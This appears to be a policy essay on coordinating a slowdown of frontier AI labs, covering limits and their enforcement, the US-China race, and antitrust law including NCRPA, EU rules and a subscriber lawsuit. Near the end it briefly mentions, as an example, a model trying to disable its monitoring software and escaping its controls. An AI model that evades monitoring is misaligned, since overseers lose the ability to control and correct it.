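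Larsen and colleagues add that labs could cheat, since a very capable model could do without the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text that contains the letter. If it gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in a billion in 1% of cases, its perplexity would rise from 4 to about 4.9, making it look much weaker than it was. They still think the limit would be better than nothing and could be one part of a good agreement. A limit on computing used for capability research would cover later training too, but officials would have to decide which experiments count as capability research.

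Whatever the limit, someone must check that labs keep to it. Embedded evaluators could look at computing records, talk to staff and see models that the lab has not released. An organisation with evaluators in several labs could also see which experiments the labs repeat, which outsiders cannot. Labs might resist this because an evaluator could carry secrets from one to another. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but checks on Anthropic alone do little to reassure it about its rivals.

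The labs would also have to agree on when the limit takes effect. The staff statement left this open, while Amodei thinks the time has already come. Labs might find it easier to agree on a trigger, such as a measured rate at which AI is speeding up research, before they know who will be ahead when it is reached. A limit that takes effect too early wastes time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time.

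An end date is easy to check, but it arrives whether or not researchers have solved the problem. A milestone in safety research, as in Pachocki's proposal, ties the limit to progress on the problem, but people may disagree about whether anyone has reached it. If the limit ends only for the lab that reaches the milestone, labs have a reason to keep their safety methods secret, which can lead them to duplicate one another's work. If it ends for everyone as soon as one lab succeeds, each lab can leave the research to the others. Requiring every lab to fund a share of the research and publish the results would reduce both problems.

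Labs need a reason not to cheat. Suppose that breaking the limit would earn a lab $3 billion, which it would keep even if evaluators found out. If evaluators catch half of all breaches, the fine must be more than $6 billion to deter the lab. If they catch 90%, a little over $3.3 billion is enough. Under the White House accord, a company that breaks its commitments faces no fine. Labs could instead punish a lab that cheats by speeding up too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but that would bring back the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

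Karpf, who studies the public writings of technology executives, makes a similar point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In his second essay, Amodei partly meets this objection by calling for legislation. He adds, in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the new law, and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas.

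### Whether labs should simply slow down alone

A lab that thinks the race is too fast can leave it without anyone's permission. Trump expressed a similar view when he told reporters AI firms should police themselves. Voluntary restraint needs no new regulator, and the burden falls on the company that believes in the danger.

The company that slows down bears most of the burden, but the benefit depends mostly on what its rivals do. In Gan's model of three racing labs, one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, which is consistent with the estimate of two to three days.

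Amodei argues that a single lab can influence the others by example. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This could work for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a risk assessment, but it is less likely to work for a delay, because a rival that also delays gives up customers it could have won by continuing. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's position at the front also encourages rivals to race, and that Amodei himself accepts that a lab can set an example from second place.

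A lab that acts alone can still make a later agreement easier. If it has tried a waiting period, it knows what it gives up by waiting and can show regulators how to verify that a lab has waited. The case for Amodei's unilateral steps is stronger if they prepare for a rule than if they replace one.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf thinks the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, because its leaders' moral concerns conflict with their financial interests. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. OpenAI did postpone its listing, which Altman said would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at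 least $30 billion from private investors, so the postponement did not necessarily mean slower research.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Amodei's case for coordination gives critics some support, since he writes that coordination would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

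A rule's design determines whether it protects the leader. Suppose the leading lab scores 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a rival scores 160, and both would normally gain 14 points a year. The table compares a rule that halves every lab's rate of progress with one that stops every lab at 174.

| After one year | Leader's score | Rival's score | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 184 | 174 | 9 months |
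| Half speed for everyone | 177 | 167 | 17 months |
| Ceiling of 174 | 174 | 174 | None |

At half speed, the rival needs almost twice as long to reach the leader's current level, so the leader can charge more than its rivals for longer. Under the ceiling, the leader loses its lead within a year. A leader that supported only rules like the half-speed one would deserve suspicion. Anthropic's 14-day wait is closer to the ceiling, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. A follower that copied the policy could catch up without waiting.

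A ceiling lets other labs catch up with the leader, so more labs are ready to race when it is lifted, and the leader loses the comfortable lead that would have let it be careful. To keep the race calmer, regulators may have to accept some protection for leaders. They could then limit prices or require leaders to sell access to rivals.

A proposal can benefit both the company that makes it and the public. Karpf's objection is a reason to give governments the power to set and enforce the limit, as he would prefer, but it does not show that the limit itself is a mistake.

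### Whether the West can slow down without China

Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China keeps its pace, the West cannot gain more time than that by slowing down alone without giving up its lead. Suppose the West is nine months ahead and halves its speed. China catches up after 18 months, in which the West has made nine months of progress and so gained nine months. Stopping completely for nine months would gain the same amount.

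That might be enough if Amodei is right that an extra year or two would make a large difference. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Prospects for one were poor in late 2026. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports Trump's refusal, although it also mentions progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei welcomed one result of that diplomacy, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It could help governments respond to an accident, but it does not let either side check how fast the other is developing AI.

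The West can also try to lengthen its lead. Amodei wants to maintain export controls on chips, and according to Mowshowitz, he argues that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Chinese labs also learn from American models, so if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and might slow down too. Both effects would give the West more time than the simple calculation suggests. But export controls may also make China less willing to sign an agreement, because it would be promising to slow down while its rival tried to hold it back.

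Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, America would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. A failed negotiation would use up part of America's lead. Suppose an agreement would give both countries another five years, and every month of extra time were equally valuable. A three-month pause would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of an agreement by more than 5 percentage points, even if researchers learned nothing during it. The required increase would be larger if the months just before the most dangerous models arrive are the most useful for safety research, because a smaller lead would take away those months.

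## What antitrust law allows competing labs to agree

A pacing agreement is a set of promises between competitors, and American law can punish such promises even when everyone involved means well. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

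Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are normally illegal per se, which means a court will rule against them without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how both standards might apply to frontier labs. The choice of standard can settle a case, because under the per se rule the labs could not defend themselves by showing that their agreement made AI safer.

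The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can all sue. A private plaintiff who wins collects treble damages, or three times the loss. If an illegal slowdown cost each of 10 million subscribers $12, their losses would total $120 million and the labs would owe them $360 million. A lab could therefore be sued even if federal officials approve of its conduct.

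### Why agreeing to hold back a product is risky

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a college sports association's limits on televised football games. The Court said that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the more lenient rule of reason because colleges can't play football unless they agree on matters such as the size of a team. It still found the television limits illegal.

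Labs could argue that courts should also judge a pause under the rule of reason, since courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements. The comparison with football is weaker, because a lab can build and sell a model without its rivals' agreement. It would be stronger if customers or regulators refused to accept any frontier model until the labs had common safety rules.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price. It argued that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition produces better results.

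Under that decision, labs can still argue that working together improves their products, because quality is part of competition, but it is much harder for them to argue that competition itself is too dangerous. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that courts might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers. But an inquiry into competition is least suited to measuring harm to people outside the market.

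Suppose a pause costs customers $5 billion and removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The pause prevents $10 billion in expected harm, so it raises welfare by $5 billion. A court that followed *Professional Engineers* strictly would count the customers' loss and leave out most of the benefit, so an agreement can be good for society and still be illegal.

### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

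Shared safety testing carries the least legal risk. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and neither gave up any freedom over prices or releases. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests the labs may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Testing an unreleased model can show a lab what its rival plans to sell, which could help the two coordinate even without a formal agreement. Labs could reduce this risk by letting only safety staff see the model and keeping prices and release dates out of the exchange.

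A research joint venture goes further, because the labs pool money or staff. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), first passed in 1984 and expanded in 1993, offers such ventures some protection. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, so the $360 million in the example above would fall to $120 million. The venture may also recover its legal fees if it wins.

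The act covers experiments, testing, the exchange of research information and production. It excludes agreements that restrict how the partners sell their products or that divide a market between them. It also excludes exchanges of information about costs, prices or marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need. Two labs could therefore jointly develop a test for dangerous biological abilities, but the act would not protect a promise that neither would release a model until both had passed. Felstead notes that the protection applies only to people making or carrying out a contract. Researchers who swap findings informally might not qualify.

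The act's definition of research is not limited to safety. Two labs that pooled their work on training methods could also qualify, and they might use the savings to develop AI faster. The law therefore treats a venture that speeds up AI more favorably than an agreement that slows it down.

An agreement to pause carries more antitrust risk than joint research, and the risk depends on how the labs arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have adequate safety precautions. In one version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells the labs when to stop.

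Using a common auditor gives labs a better argument for the rule of reason, especially if the tests are objective and the auditor has no discretion. Felstead also suggests that the auditor might count as a standard-setting body, which the NCRPA protects in a similar way to a joint venture. But the main problem remains even with separate contracts. If lab B must stop work because lab A's model fails, the effect is much the same as if they had agreed to stop together.

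The labs could drop that requirement, so that only the lab whose model failed had to stop. This would be legally safer but less effective. A lab that stopped would lose customers to rivals that might be building equally dangerous models, so labs would have more reason to choose auditors who set easy tests.

The riskiest arrangement is a formal pact in which labs promise one another directly to pause. It openly restricts output, so a court could find it illegal per se. Felstead points out that the features that make a pact effective also make it easier to prove in court. Labs need clear commitments, inspections and penalties to trust one another, and all of these are evidence of an agreement. A pact to halve the pace of development, or to stay below a fixed level of capability, would face the same difficulty.

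A lab that pauses alone makes no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 was legally safe if the company made the decision independently. Courts have held that competitors don't break the law merely by watching and following one another. The legality of OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it is less clear. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would have to agree to accept its help, and the two might then have an illegal agreement to limit output.

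### Whether avoided duplication counts as a benefit

American courts can count savings from avoided duplication in an agreement's favour if the savings lead to cheaper, better or earlier products. But the labs must make those savings by combining their work, not by agreeing to keep to separate areas. Felstead gives the example of two labs that avoid duplication by agreeing that one will serve businesses and the other consumers. Dividing a market this way is a per se offence, and the saving is no defence.

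Suppose two labs each spend $1 billion on research for business products and $1 billion on research for consumer products, and all of it overlaps. If they divide the market, with one serving businesses and the other consumers, they save $2 billion, but each faces less competition and can charge more. If they do the research together and both sell both products, they save the same $2 billion and customers still have a choice. It makes economic sense for the law to treat the two plans differently, because the labs are likely to pass much of the saving on to customers only under the second.

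The Justice Department and the FTC once had guidelines, issued in 2000, that described "safety zones" in which they would presume that a collaboration was lawful. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. In March 2026, a White House official counted at least five frontier labs and called it "a blessing" that they kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). With five labs, at most two could have pooled their research within the second safety zone, because three had to remain outside the collaboration.

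This test would have preserved some redundancy. But the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and Felstead doubts these zones would have helped the leading labs much anyway.

A full merger would fall under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. American officials give weight to cost savings only if the companies can verify them, could not achieve them without merging, and would pass enough of the benefit on to customers. A merger of all the frontier labs would have great difficulty meeting these conditions, however much duplicated research it ended. Congress could, however, pass a special law to allow a joint project.

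European Union law has a more explicit test. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that improve production or promote technical or economic progress. To qualify, an agreement must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only necessary restrictions, and leave enough competition in place. Savings from avoiding duplicated work could count as economic progress, but the agreement would still have to meet the other conditions.

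The EU also exempts many joint research agreements by regulation. The regulation describes such agreements as most likely to bring progress when the partners have complementary skills, assets or activities. That fits a lab with unusual data and a lab with unusual chips better than two labs that repeat each other's experiments. Competitors qualify for the automatic exemption only if their combined market share is 25% or less, which would probably exclude a venture between the market leaders. The regulation also lists quicker product launches among the benefits to consumers, so a slowdown is hard to defend on the same grounds.

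### The request for a waiver

In his essay calling for pacing, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between labs, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant joint testing and Amodei also meant limits on speed. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

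Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. By the time labs were openly discussing a slowdown, opposition was strong. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give the most powerful companies in history an exemption.

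Officials had been wary of cooperation for months. In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said that America should lead in AI without companies breaking the rules on collaboration and sharing information (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones work together.

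The administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shield the companies from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes companies asking both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The objection is stronger against this than against a waiver for certain conversations, because permission to set the pace of the whole industry could protect the leaders for years. A waiver to discuss how a model escaped its controls would do little to keep out a new lab.

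Labs could not safely rely on government encouragement in place of an antitrust exemption. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies' price-fixing was illegal even if federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. The White House accord might make a federal lawsuit less likely, but it did not change the Sherman Act.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

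On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, seeking to represent other subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their argument that subscribers pay partly for the quick improvements that competition produces. If the labs agree to improve their models more slowly, the plaintiffs argue, subscribers get less for their money.

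Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies only on public statements and press reports. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' favourable replies as acceptance. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs want treble damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

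The complaint does not allege that the labs' safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs don't need to show that, because good motives are no defense if the agreement was illegal per se. They say they object to a private agreement that takes effect without government regulation or an exemption, not to companies asking the government for either.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving that an agreement exists. Several executives can support an idea in public without promising one another anything, and the labs had not settled on any common limit by December. Lehane's statement is better evidence, but companies can work together for weeks on testing methods without agreeing to slow down. To win damages, the plaintiffs must also show a loss, which will be hard because the labs kept releasing stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A court order to prevent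 future harm would require only a threat of loss.

The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. The complaint presents Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the labs knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accepted that reasoning, a lab would have less reason to ask in public whether a plan was legal. The case still appeared undecided in early December.

### What the agencies and outside experts favour

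The agencies may clarify the law without granting an exemption. By June 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead reports several submissions requesting protection for joint safety work by AI labs. Ferguson might support guidance despite his suspicion of exemptions, since he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old guidelines.

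In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI development for safety needed special legal protection. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Their answers suggest that the agencies had not yet settled the question. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that limit competition. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models directly, arguing that developers had shown they would not put safety first.

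The experts disagreed about whether existing law allows enough safety work. Some thought that the rule of reason could separate real safety work from collusion. One replied that this would require agencies and courts to weigh lost competition against benefits unrelated to competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. That objection matters little for shared testing, which need not suppress any competition, but a great deal for a pause. The Chamber quotes only a handful of anonymous answers, so they are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

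### Comparing the legal remedies

A good remedy would let labs do useful safety work together without letting them use it to raise prices or protect their lead. The table compares five options.

| Remedy | What it could permit | Protection from private lawsuits | Risk of sheltering a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Testing, shared safety research, perhaps some audited pauses | Weak | Low |
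| Business review letter | One specific plan | Weak | Low |
| Exemption for sharing safety information | Exchange of incidents, methods and test results | Strong | Moderate |
| Exemption for agreed pauses | Pauses that meet set conditions | Strong | High unless outsiders control them |
| Legal mandate | Any limit the law imposes | Strong | Low, though labs may influence the rule |

Agency guidance is the quickest way to help many labs at once. It could confirm that shared testing is normally lawful and explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. But guidance does not bind courts or stop subscribers from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. For the same reasons, a cartel would find it hard to use guidance as protection.

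Labs can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether it would sue. The department can say that it has no present intention to sue, say that it would sue, or decline to answer. Officials see the details before the labs act, so they can object to any part that goes further than safety requires. The letter suits a proposal such as a common auditor, whose legality depends on its design. It protects labs less than an exemption would, because the department can change its mind and others can still sue.

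A narrow exemption could be modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Felstead supports a draft bill by the Law Reform Institute that would protect exchanges of information or assistance intended to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". Under the draft, the antitrust agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

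A report that a model had tried to disable its monitoring software is clearly about safety. A rival's release schedule could also be relevant to safety, because it shows when a new danger might arrive, but it would be just as useful to a cartel. Congress could word a law to protect the first kind of exchange and exclude prices, customers and release dates, much as the NCRPA excludes most commercial information.

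An exemption for pauses would cover the agreements that labs find hardest to make legally, but it would also be the easiest to abuse. Felstead suggests amending the NCRPA to allow limits on output that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, through a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. These conditions would help only if somebody other than the labs enforced them. Suppose three labs each earn an extra $500 million for every month they delay an expensive new generation of models. If they could decide when the danger had passed, each would profit from finding new dangers that prolonged the pause. An outside body would need to decide when the pause starts and ends.

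Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides something that resembles such an exemption. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and gives the companies involved a legal defence against antitrust claims for carrying them out. It might allow an agreement without a new law, but only if the president wanted one and the pause could qualify as a defence measure.

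A legal mandate removes the need for labs to agree. A lab that stops because the law requires it is not conspiring with its rivals, so Alaga and Schuett's version with legal pausing requirements carries no antitrust risk. A mandate also binds labs that would have refused to sign a pact, and officials can punish labs that violate it. Congress had not passed such a mandate by early December 2026.

Labs could still shape a mandate to suit themselves. A safety test that cost every developer $1 billion would be a small expense for Anthropic and could keep a new lab out of the market. But legislators can hear from smaller labs, customers and independent researchers before they set a rule, and they can change it if it protects the leaders more than the public. Outsiders have no such chance to influence a private pact, so the case for a mandate is strongest for limits on the speed of development.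 Clear guidance would probably be enough for most shared testing and joint safety research.
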